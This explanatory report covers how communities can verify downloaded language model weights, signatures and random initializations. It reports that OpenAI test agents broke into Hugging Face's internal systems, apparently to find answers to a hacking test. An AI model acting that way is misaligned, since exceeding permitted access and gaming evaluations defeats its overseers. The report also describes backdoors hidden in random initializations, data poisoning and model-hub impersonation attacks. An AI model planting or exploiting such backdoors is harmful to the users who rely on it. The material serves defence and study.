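# How a community can verify shared language model weights and initializations, and what this means for policy suggestions

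## What is shared and what can be claimed about it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time, calculating from the words so far how likely each possible next fragment is. Its architecture and weights determine that calculation. The architecture specifies the arithmetic and usually fits into a few files of readable code. The weights are the billions of numbers used in the arithmetic, and a person who opens a file of them sees only numbers. Training produces the weights through a long automatic process of small adjustments.

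Many developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. A group that wants its own language model usually starts from such a download, because adapting a model costs far less than training one from scratch. The group then relies on strangers' claims about who made the files and what they were made from. Verifying shared weights means testing those claims one at a time. This matters more when the model helps write public policy proposals, since a slight slant in the weights could reach everyone who uses the service.

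### From random numbers to a usable model

A file in safetensors, a common format for weights, starts with a short header, followed by the weights themselves as blocks of numbers. The header lists each block's name, shape, number format and position in the file. It does not have to identify who trained the model or what it was trained on. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the full download of a model with 7 billion parameters (a parameter is effectively one weight) at roughly 15 GB.

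Before training, a program fills every block of weights with random-looking numbers, typically small values scattered around zero. The result is the random initialization. A generator computes the entire sequence from one short number, the seed, so two people who run the same generator in the same way from seed 42 get the same billions of values. At this point the model produces gibberish. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages that follow. Pre-training, the most expensive stage, trains the model from scratch on massive amounts of text, and developers save snapshots, called checkpoints, along the way. This produces a base model, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

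The word "initialization" is ambiguous because practitioners use it for both random starting weights and weights that have already been trained. A developer who "initialized with seed 42" started from random numbers, while one who "initialized from Llama" started from weights that Meta had trained, and so inherited whatever that training had put into them. "Starting checkpoint" is a clearer term for trained weights used this way.

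Fine-tuning means further training from a starting checkpoint, usually on a much smaller and more specialized set of texts. It can change every weight, which produces a new file as large as the old one. Volunteers with little hardware more often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that corrects the original ones without changing them. In the popular LoRA method, the correction to a table of weights is the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (about 16.8 million numbers), two thin tables that are 16 numbers wide hold 131,072 numbers in total, under 1% of the original. An adapter is useless without a base model, and adding it to the wrong one gives a different model. The course notes *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) therefore say that anyone who releases an adapter should document the exact base model and revision. The publisher can also add the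 correction to the base weights and release one full-size file, which is convenient to run but no longer shows which part came from the base and which from the volunteers.

A merge combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, with no further training. The simplest merge takes a weighted average at every position, say 0.6 times the number in model A plus 0.4 times the number in model B. Another common recipe starts from a shared base *B* and adds scaled differences:

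*W* = *B* + λ₁(*W*₁ − *B*) + λ₂(*W*₂ − *B*)

Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ are two fine-tuned versions of *B*, and the λs set how much each one contributes. Such sums usually need models with the same architecture, since otherwise their weights do not correspond position by position. People also quantize models, storing each weight with fewer bits to shrink the file. A quantized copy behaves much like the original, although nearly every number in it has changed slightly.

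Developers differ in what they release with the weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open weights, open data (the developer publishes all or most of the training data) and an open pipeline (the code and documentation for processing the data, training and evaluation). It lists Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 as models with open weights only. OLMo, Pythia and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 come with all three. Outsiders can inspect much more of these fully open models, but publishing the data and code does not prove that they produced the released weights.

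### An invented example

A hypothetical civic group in a mid-sized town wants to help residents turn complaints into workable proposals. It downloads an open model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per weight. Volunteers fine-tune the model on local material such as council minutes. A hosting company runs the fine-tuned model behind a public website, where residents describe a problem, such as a dangerous crossing or a shortage of school places, and the model drafts policy suggestions. The group did not train the original model, does not own the servers, and knows some of its volunteers only by their user names.

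### Six claims

A publisher, or the group itself, can make six different claims about such a model:

1. These are the files we released.
2. This random initialization came from this seed.
3. This model descends from that one, or from no other model.
4. This data and this recipe produced these weights.
5. The weights contain no hidden behaviour.
6. This is the model that answers on the website.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, as the civic group could discover in ordinary ways. People tend to treat them as one claim when they use a phrase like "a verified model".

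The group's download may match the developer's release bit for bit, which a cryptographic signature can help establish, even if the developer's page gives the wrong seed. This could happen if the first training run crashed, the engineers restarted it from another seed, and no one corrected the page.

A correct seed does not prove that a model was trained from the initialization it generates. A developer can publish a random initialization that anyone can regenerate, then train from a competitor's checkpoint instead and advertise the model as built from scratch.

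The volunteers could also be right about their model's ancestry but wrong about its training data. In this case, the model does descend from the 8-billion-parameter model they name, but their page lists only ten years of council minutes as the fine-tuning data, and one volunteer also mixed in several hundred leaflets from a landlords' association.

A model can contain a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input, even if the developer's list of training data is accurate and complete. The developer may have unknowingly collected web pages that somebody planted to create one. Zingg and colleagues note that a few poisoned documents are often enough, and that there is too much training data for anyone to inspect in the necessary depth.

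Finally, the volunteers' weights may be clean, while the hosting company answers from a smaller and cheaper model whenever traffic is heavy.

If one claim about a model is false, the others may still be true. A file that differs from the official release may be a harmless conversion to another format, and a model whose stated origin is false may behave well. Even when all six claims are true, the model can still give bad advice.

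A skeptic can check a claim that one model descends from another by comparing the two. It is harder to check a claim that a model descends from no other, because a comparison covers only the models somebody thought to include. There have been disputes over both kinds of claim. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that in June 2024 people showed that the Llama3-V project was substantially a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis linking Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied the derivation. In their account, such inquiries happened because someone with the right skills had a free weekend, and their tool, modelDNA, is meant to make the comparison routine.

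### Who might deceive, and who might simply err

Which check is worth making depends on whom the group has reason to doubt. The outsider with the least access is a redistributor, who alters a popular model's weights and offers the copy under the original name. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a phishing site that imitates the genuine download page. They also include in this class a person who only plants text on public sites, hoping that a developer's scraper will collect it. That person controls a tiny part of the data and cannot know when, or whether, the planted text will enter a training run.

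An insider works for the developer and can reach the data, the training code or the weights, but has to get any tampering past colleagues, code review and tests before release. The developer as an organization doesn't face this obstacle because it controls everything up to the published files. A signature that proves the files came from the developer therefore doesn't protect against the developer itself. Zingg and colleagues point out that even when someone finds a backdoor, it is hard to prove that the developer put it there, since a third party could have poisoned the data first.

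Community projects depend on contributors. For *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote to 236 researchers and obtained 61 models, which they combined into systems of up to 32. By design, participants handed over trained models and kept their training data. This makes it easy to take part, but whoever assembles the system can't inspect how the weights were made. In the civic group, the equivalent contributor is a volunteer who sends in an adapter with a friendly description of it.

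The host is last in the chain and decides which weights load when a resident presses the button. A host might substitute another model to save money, or add a filter or a hidden instruction without changing the weights.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions. A single participant in this long chain can introduce harmful behaviour, and it is then hard to establish who is accountable for the harm.

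Most false or missing statements about models are probably due to haste or carelessness rather than deception. Somebody uploads last week's checkpoint, copies a description from a sister model, or forgets to mention the parent. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them in software. Nearly two thirds of the publishers who answered the question said that time pressure always or often kept them from documenting a model completely. About one in ten said the same about wanting to keep the base model's details proprietary. Publishers have a reason to prefer the innocent explanation, so the survey may overstate the difference, but the difference is large. The repairs are often simple too. In *Add base_model metadata*, a Hugging Face employee posting as davanstrien proposed filling in the missing parent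 on one published model's page, and the change was accepted.

A wrong statement about the base model misleads the civic group whether the publisher was dishonest or careless. The difference matters mainly when the group decides how thoroughly to check. A careless publisher will not have disguised anything, so a simple comparison will usually expose an honest mistake, even if a determined forger could defeat that comparison.

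### How thin the record is

To learn about any model's past, the civic group would first check the model's page on Hugging Face, the largest public host of models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, counted 2,942,466 public model records there in a 2026 snapshot, close to the 2.9 million that Bin Adil and Aamir give for July. Uploaders created 1,145,805 of these records in 2025.

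A model's page on Hugging Face can carry a model card, which is a free-form description, and a separate field for the model's parent. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the uploader enters one or more parents, and the site infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge, unless the uploader specifies the relation. The card and the parent field are both optional, and Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* states explicitly that model cards are not required. The site doesn't check the parent field against the weights, so an uploader can enter a false parent.

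Bin Adil and Aamir report that over 60% of the models document no parentage. They take the figure from *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025), which instead states that over 60% of models have no documentation of any kind and fewer than 30% specify a parent. The statement about documentation looks too strong. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a model card for 67.04% of models, and Horwitz and colleagues themselves write "over 50%" in another passage. The discrepancy may come from an older count. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined about 800,000 models and found that at least 36% had no card; the figure reached about 60% only when it included cards with no useful information about the model's origin. The claim that over 60% of models document no parentage is still sound and perhaps low, because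 if fewer than 30% specify a parent, more than 70% do not.

A model trained from scratch has no parent, so its card can correctly leave the field empty. A completed field may still be uninformative. The 2024 count included a manual reading of 500 cards, which led to an estimate that fewer than half of the apparently useful ones named the immediate parent. Many named only the original model in the family. From such a card, the civic group would learn that its download derives from Llama, but not that three strangers had modified it since.

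Training data often goes unrecorded too, even for models with some users. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined the models on the site that had at least one "like" in August 2025, along with their ancestors, and could link 26% of them (39,942 of 152,246) to a training dataset. Erfan and colleagues found that 39% of models with more than 100 downloads (38,542 of 97,940) list datasets.

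Few people make up for these gaps by examining the weights. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. To confirm their base model, 60.0% of publishers and 40.0% of users relied on the platform's tags and cards, while 24.0% of publishers and 14.7% of users had audited the model by hand or inspected its weights. The sample is small, and only about 6% of the people invited took part. People who answer a long questionnaire about documentation are likely to be more careful than average, so the true shares who trace or inspect models may well be lower.

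## Checking that the files are the ones the publisher released

Of the six claims, "these are the files we released" is the easiest to test. If the publisher signs its releases, a volunteer with an ordinary computer can do it in a few minutes, without knowing anything about what the weights do. The procedure has six steps:

1. Find out the publisher's account name and signing identity from a source other than the download page.
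2. Download one exact revision of the model.
3. Compute the hash of every file.
4. Compare the hashes with the list that the publisher signed.
5. Confirm that a public log contains the signature, if the publisher used such a log.
6. Keep a copy of the files, and check them again before loading them.

The volunteer should check the whole download, because the weights are only part of it and the other files also affect the answers:

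- The tokenizer splits text into fragments and assigns each one a number. If someone swaps the numbers for "approve" and "reject", the model reads one word as the other and prints the wrong one in its answers.
- The configuration files hold settings such as the number of layers and the way the model keeps track of word order. A wrong value can break the model, or make it worse only on long documents.
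- The chat template is a short script that wraps each message in the markers the model learned in training. It can also add text, so one extra line could tell the model to favour a certain company in every answer.
- Some downloads include program code for an unusual architecture, and this code runs on the group's own computer.

### Finding the real publisher

An attacker can succeed without breaking any cryptography if the volunteer downloads from the wrong account. In May 2026 an account called Open-OSS posted a fake version of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI project, that installed a program to steal data from the user's computer. According to Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026), the page copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and kept the link to OpenAI's documentation. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the repository reached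 first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers may have inflated that number. Hugging Face removed the repository after the security company HiddenLayer reported it. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that an account is genuine.

An older demonstration, PoisonGPT, altered the weights themselves. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded the result under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of the real developer, EleutherAI. Google argued that signatures make such attacks detectable, because a tampered model either fails verification or can be traced to the attacker who signed it. Tracing the signer helps only a user who knows whose signature to expect. Someone who controls the EleuterAI account can sign as EleuterAI, and the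 verification program will report success to anyone who enters that name.

The volunteer should take the account name and signing identity from the developer's own website or technical report, because a forger who controls the download page can put a matching false identity there.

### Pinning an exact revision

Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository. Git is a program that records versions of a folder and labels each version, or commit, with an identifier calculated from its contents. Software that requests a model by author and name alone normally gets the newest version, whoever uploaded it.

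Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after an organization deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name. They looked for models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered from deleted accounts, then registered abandoned account names and uploaded their own models under the original model names. Both cloud services deployed the substitutes, which gave the researchers access to the environments running them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register.

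A transferred model is more dangerous than a deleted one, which at least causes an error that somebody may notice. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new owner, so code that uses the old name keeps working. If the old account later disappears and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and the same request fetches the attacker's model. Google began scanning daily for models with missing authors after Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, but the two researchers still considered the general risk unsolved that September.

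The first recommendation is to request a specific commit. If an attacker recreates a repository's name with different contents, the commit identifier will also be different, so the request should fail instead of fetching the substitute. The volunteer should record the full identifier rather than a label such as "v1.0", which the publisher can move to other files. Git has traditionally calculated its identifiers with SHA-1, an older method, and researchers can construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. The volunteer can therefore use the commit identifier to find the files, but should confirm them with a stronger hash.

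### Hashing the files

The usual hash function is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, normally written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated hash. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one.

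If someone changes a single weight in the civic group's 8-billion-parameter model from 0.0125 to 0.0126, the hash of the file that contains it changes completely. Nobody can tell from the new hash whether one weight changed or all of them, or whether the change matters. A computer that hashes 500 megabytes per second needs only about 32 seconds for 16 GB.

A hash is useful only if the volunteer has a trustworthy hash to compare it with. A hash from the same page as the file will reveal a damaged download, but an attacker who controls the page can replace both.

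### Checking the publisher's signature

A digital signature ties a hash to its publisher. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. A program uses the private key and the hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes this check.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed it with companies including Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. One signature covers a whole set of files, which can include weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, explains why this is better than signing each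 file separately. With separate signatures, users would have to collect and check many of them, and the files could get out of sync.

The publisher's program works as follows:

1. It hashes every file. It can hash several files at once, and it can split very large ones into portions.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest, in a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
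3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

The volunteer's program first checks the signature on the manifest. It then hashes each file on disk and compares the result with the file's entry in the manifest. If an attacker changes the weights, their hashes will no longer match the manifest, and editing the manifest to match would invalidate the signature.

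The protection covers only files in the manifest. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues don't mention chat templates by name. On Hugging Face the template is usually a separate file or part of the tokenizer's configuration, so a signature over the whole folder will cover it, but the volunteer should check that it is in the manifest. Users can also tell the verification program to skip files. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to exclude Git's bookkeeping files. That exclusion is reasonable, but a careless user could also skip a file that affects the model's behaviour.

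Even when nobody can forge a signature, a dishonest distributor can remove it and offer the model as unsigned, or supply an older version that the publisher signed but has since corrected. To guard against both attacks, users need to refuse unsigned copies and know which revision to expect. CoSAI's statement that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model holds only if users meet the first condition.

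### Sigstore and the public log

Publishers who keep a private key for years may lose it or have it stolen, and a thief can then sign anything in their name. Sigstore, a set of tools and services, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for models. The signer logs in with an existing account, in the same way that people use one company's account to log in to another company's website. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a signing key to that account and is valid only long enough to sign one model. The signer's program signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public log.

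The log is append-only, meaning that its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. It achieves this by combining hashes. For a log with four entries, whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄, the operator calculates

*root* = *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄))

where *H* hashes its two inputs together. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₄ and *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂). The verifier hashes the third entry, combines it with those two values and checks that the result equals the root. This proof of inclusion stays short even for a large log: with about a million entries, it takes 20 hashes. If the operator changes an old entry, the root changes too, and anyone who saved the earlier root can show that the log no longer agrees with it.

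The publisher distributes the certificate and the proof of inclusion with the model, so the volunteer doesn't have to search the log by hand. The volunteer enters the expected identity and the service that confirms it, such as an email address and a login provider, and the program checks the rest. Because the log records when the signature appeared, the check still works long after the certificate expires.

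Sigstore presents the log as a defence against a rogue insider who signs a model in the company's name. The log makes such a signature public but doesn't block it, so the company will discover it only if someone there regularly searches the log for the company's identities.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. Each signed model has a "Signed" badge on its page, and users can download NVIDIA's certificate to verify the signature themselves. The certificate comes from the same online service as the models, so a cautious group should also confirm it through another channel. IBM uses Sigstore to sign Granite models under a named IBM email identity. HiddenLayer reported that Google was prototyping the system with Kaggle,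 Google's model hub.

NVIDIA's illustration of the badge shows a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. The signature proves that NVIDIA published the files in this copy, but a group that wants to confirm that Meta released the same files needs evidence from Meta.

OpenSSF has proposed that model hubs sign each upload with the uploader's identity, verify the signature automatically and display the result. It is unclear whether Hugging Face displays or enforces OpenSSF signatures in late 2026. Sigstore's announcement says only that the software makes integration with Hugging Face possible. The civic group should therefore run the verification program itself and draw no conclusion from whether the hub shows a badge.

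If the publisher doesn't sign its models, the volunteer can still compare the files' hashes with those from the publisher's website, another hub, or groups that downloaded the model earlier. If the hashes match, it's unlikely that someone altered only the civic group's copy, but an attacker could still have replaced the files before any of these sources got them.

### Converted and quantized copies

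Many copies made in good faith will fail the comparison. If a volunteer quantizes the civic group's model from 16 bits per weight to 4, reducing it from 16 GB to about 4 GB, the publisher's signature will no longer match. Saving the same weights in a different file format also breaks the match, and rearranging the header of a safetensors file can too.

CoSAI's guidance is that whoever alters a model must sign the result. For the civic group, a useful record would include:

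- the hash of the original model's manifest
- the name, version and settings of the conversion program
- the hashes of the converted files
- the signature of the volunteer who made the conversion

Another volunteer can then start from the publisher's files and repeat the conversion. If the program gives identical output each time, matching hashes confirm the record, so nobody has to trust the first volunteer. If the output varies, the group must compare the two sets of weights directly, which gives weaker evidence.

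CoSAI calls a series of such records signature chaining and places it at the second of three maturity levels, above signing a single model. A single missing record breaks the chain, because nobody can then trace the parent named in the next signature back to the original publisher.

### Keeping a copy, and the July 2026 breach

After verifying the download, the group should store it somewhere it controls and load the model only from there. Saraf and Balassiano recommend this for sensitive uses so that later changes on the hub can't affect the service. CoSAI recommends verifying the files immediately after download and, ideally, again just before loading them, because someone could alter the stored copy in the meantime.

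In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems, raising the question of whether they had altered any of the models that millions of people download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted applications). It made a stronger claim about the company's own software, which had been "verified clean". In a later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company said it believed the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on a test of hacking ability, because the agent had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. An agent with that aim would have had no obvious reason to alter other people's models.

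These statements give the civic group little reason to suspect its weights, but they depend on the records and judgment of the company that was breached. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no unauthorized package doesn't mean the intruders were unable to change one. Two outside AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, were also involved, but OpenAI (2026) describes their work as an assessment of how the models behaved, which is not an audit of the files on Hugging Face.

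Signatures and saved copies let users check the files themselves. A group that downloaded a model in June can download the same commit again and compare the hashes. If the publisher signed the model, the group can verify the signature instead. A group without an older copy, a signature or independently recorded hashes has to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

### Files that run code when loaded

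Opening some model files can give an attacker control of the computer. Pickle, Python's traditional format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding each object, which a program follows when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that start other programs or copy private data. The volunteer should therefore verify files before loading them.

The safetensors format avoids this problem because it contains only a header and blocks of numbers. Hive Security explains that such a file can't execute code by design, and that a model without a safetensors version needs extra scrutiny. When only an older format is available, the next best choice is to use a setting in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, that restricts loading to weights. CoSAI suggests that organizations can write such preferences into their rules, for example by rejecting every pickle file, even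 one with a valid signature.

Safetensors protects only against code in the weights file. A download may also contain Python files, and common loading software will run them if the user allows it. The civic group should leave that option off, or have someone read the code first. It should also be suspicious of any instruction to run an installation script. A safetensors file could still hold altered weights, such as PoisonGPT's, so the format doesn't make the weights trustworthy.

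### What a valid signature proves

A signature can expose only changes made after signing, and NVIDIA signs its models just before publication. CoSAI notes that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing at both times. Google (2025) states that even a signature made during training depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy and uncompromised.

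CoSAI treats every signed statement as a claim by a particular identity. A publisher can sign a statement that it released certain files, as well as statements about the training data or a test score. The signature prevents other people from changing these statements but doesn't make them true. If a statement turns out to be false, users know who made it and can stop trusting that publisher. CoSAI also says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

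Suppose an association of car-park operators trains a model to suggest more parking whenever a resident asks about a town centre. It publishes the weights in safetensors under its own name, signs the complete manifest and records the signature in Sigstore's log. The civic group carries out all six steps correctly and every check passes, but the valid signature proves only that the association signed those files.

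## Publishing and checking a random initialization

A signature shows who released a file of trained weights, but confirming that the stated training run produced them can take as much compute as the run itself. A random initialization is much easier to check than any later weights in a model's history. Anyone with the program and the seed can regenerate it with little compute and compare hashes to confirm an exact match, without trusting the publisher.

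The hypothetical civic group fine-tunes a trained model, so it uses random initialization only in its adapters. LoRA usually fills one of its two thin tables with random numbers and the other with zeros, so that the correction starts at zero. Checking the initialization becomes more important if the group joins groups in other towns to train a small model, say one with 1 billion parameters, from scratch. If they want to average their results during training, they all need to start from the same numbers, so one group would generate the initialization and the others would download it.

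### Regenerating the numbers

At four bytes per weight, the initialization of this shared model is a 4 GB file. To let others regenerate it, the publisher needs to release:

- the program that fills the weights, with the exact version of every library it uses
- the name of the random number generator, and the seed
- the distribution for each block of weights (a tensor), such as a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02
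- the number format, such as 32 or 16 bits per weight
- the order in which the program fills the tensors
- the SHA-256 hash of each tensor's numbers

A volunteer runs the program, hashes each tensor and compares the results with the list. An ordinary computer can do this within minutes. Separate hashes are more useful than one hash of the whole file because they show which tensor differs and aren't affected by changes in the file's header. If every hash matches, the publisher's weights are exactly those the program generates from this seed.

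The publisher should also state what each seed controls. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) used a single seed for both the initial weights and the order of the training data. Other projects use separate seeds for the two, so "seed 42" on a model card may not be the seed for the initial weights.

### Why an honest copy may not match

The same seed gives the same weights only if the program uses the generator in the same way. Suppose a generator produces 0.3, −1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, and a tiny model has two tensors, A and B, with two weights each. A program that fills A first gives it 0.3 and −1.2. A program that fills B first gives A the values 0.8 and 0.1 instead, so both hashes change. Several other ordinary differences can break the match:

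- A new version of a library may change the generator or the default scale of the weights. PyTorch doesn't promise the same random numbers from one version to the next.
- The main processor and the graphics processor of one computer may use different generators. In PyTorch, seed 42 gives different numbers on each.
- Developers often split (shard) a large model across many processors, each of which fills its own part. The result can then depend on how many processors they used.
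- A program needs operations such as logarithms and cosines to turn the generator's raw output into a bell curve, and two processors may round the last digit differently.
- Generating 32-bit numbers and rounding them to 16 bits can give different results from generating 16-bit numbers directly.
- If the program shuffles the data with the same generator first, every later number shifts.

A small project can avoid most of these problems by generating the whole file on a CPU, in a single process with fixed library versions, and splitting it up afterwards. A larger project can use a counter-based generator, which calculates each number directly from the seed and the number's position, so the result doesn't depend on the filling order or the number of processors.

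A mismatch is more likely to come from one of these differences than from tampering. The volunteer can download the publisher's file and compare its numbers with their own. If the numbers agree to six or seven digits, rounding is the likely cause. If they are completely different, someone has to find out which version or filling order the publisher actually used. If nobody can, the groups should discard the file and generate a new one, since a random initialization is easy to replace.

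### Random-looking numbers can hide a backdoor

A publisher might release the initialization file without a working program to generate it and invite others to test whether its numbers look random. A volunteer could check that they average zero, have the right spread and form a bell curve. These tests can expose a crude forgery, but they can't rule out a hidden pattern.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that tampered random numbers can hide a backdoor in two simple kinds of network. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company can tamper with the random numbers even if the bank chooses the data and the training method and makes the company prove that it followed them. The program is then as accurate on ordinary applications as one without the backdoor,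 but its decision reverses when someone makes a small secret change to an application. The company could sell that change to applicants. Even if the bank inspects all the weights, training data and random numbers, no efficient program can detect the backdoor.

The first construction concerns random Fourier features, a method in which one layer of random weights stays fixed and training adjusts only the layer after it. The network decides between two answers by calculating

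*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)) )

Here *x* is the input as a list of numbers, the *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random, and training sets only the *w*ᵢ. The tampered *g*ᵢ contain a pattern that matches a secret key. When someone adds the key to an input, the cosines change sign together, so their sum changes sign and the answer flips.

Detecting the pattern would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, the problem of telling an ordinary bell-shaped cloud of points from one with faint, evenly spaced layers in a secret direction. An efficient solution would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers consider these problems hard enough to base new encryption standards on them.

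The second construction applies to networks with a single hidden layer of random weights and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The secret change makes the inputs to that layer vary more, which raises the output. The construction is undetectable if sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a direction in which noisy data has slightly more spread, when only a few coordinates contribute to that direction. Goldwasser and colleagues base this assumption on the planted clique conjecture, which is that no efficient program can find a group of people who all know one another if somebody has hidden the group in a large random network of acquaintances.

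These proofs are strong, but the first backdoor has weaknesses. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that a person without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the key holder's. The key therefore gives its owner no special power, but the bank is still at risk because anyone could fool its program. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key and apply it to every other input.

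*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) shows that the first construction can be built with ordinary scientific software, without specialist cryptographic tools. The main test used inputs of 64 numbers and 1,200 random features. The tampered network was right 68.8% of the time, against 68.4% for a clean one. The real key flipped 86.9% of the tampered network's decisions, while a random fake key flipped 48.9%, which is about chance. With better settings, the real key flipped at least 99.8%.

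Collins and colleagues then applied six statistical tests, three to the weights and three to the networks' behaviour, and none found a significant difference between tampered and clean networks. They also compared two clean networks and again found no difference. This second comparison shows only that the tests don't raise false alarms, though Collins and colleagues treat it as a check that the tests were powerful enough. The experiment used at most 128 numbers per input, and they don't claim that the underlying problem is hard at that size. A search designed for this pattern might find it. They also suggest that stored inputs could reveal that the backdoor was being used, because the same change would recur in otherwise unrelated inputs.

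### Patterns that unlimited computing power could not find

Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee only that detection would take too much computation. For another kind of network, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that even unlimited computation would hardly help with detection. That network's first layer is a random projection, which uses a table of numbers drawn from a bell curve to compress *n* input numbers into *m* output numbers, with *m* much smaller than *n*. The attacker changes only how this table is generated.

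They measure detectability by the total variation distance, ε. For any test, the probability of reporting tampering differs by at most ε between a tampered and a clean network. They prove that for a table that compresses *n* numbers into *m*, ε is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. For *n* = 1,000,000 and *m* = 100, the square root is 0.01.

Unlike in the loan example, adding this backdoor's key to an input changes the input considerably but hardly changes the output. In a system that compares faces or documents, the key holder could make the system treat two different items as almost identical. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove, under standard assumptions about lattices, that nobody can efficiently find comparably close pairs without the key. The key holder's advantage grows exponentially with the compression ratio *n*/*m*. An honest developer could use the same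 method to prove authorship, since only the person who generated the table can produce such a pair.

The proof requires three conditions:

1. The first layer is a compressing table of bell-curve numbers, and training never changes it.
2. In the rest of the network, small changes in the input can't cause very large changes in the output, and large changes can't almost disappear.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

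As a demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The network's fixed first layer compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers, and a simple classifier using that layer's output was about 89% accurate. For this layer √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.57, so the proof guarantees little at this size. They leave a precise estimate to future work.

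In separate tests with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the key changed the output by less than a billionth. The best of three search algorithms found changes of 0.03 to 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger. A standard test of whether numbers follow a bell curve found nothing unusual in any row of a tampered table. However, a backdoor this strong is no longer guaranteed to escape detection by someone with unlimited computation. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss it, but they haven't proved this.

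### What this means for language models

None of these proofs covers an ordinary language model. Goldwasser and colleagues' two constructions apply to networks with a single hidden layer of fixed random weights. Bogdanov and colleagues allow many layers but require the first to stay fixed. A language model normally has dozens of layers, and training changes all of them.

Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 result by other researchers that does extend to language models, but they describe it as far from practical. It requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

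A planted pattern would also have to survive training. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors in trained weights can. They prove that an attacker can rebuild any finished network so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method of small adjustments, leaves it unchanged. They leave open whether patterns planted in the random numbers can survive training, and Collins and colleagues didn't test this.

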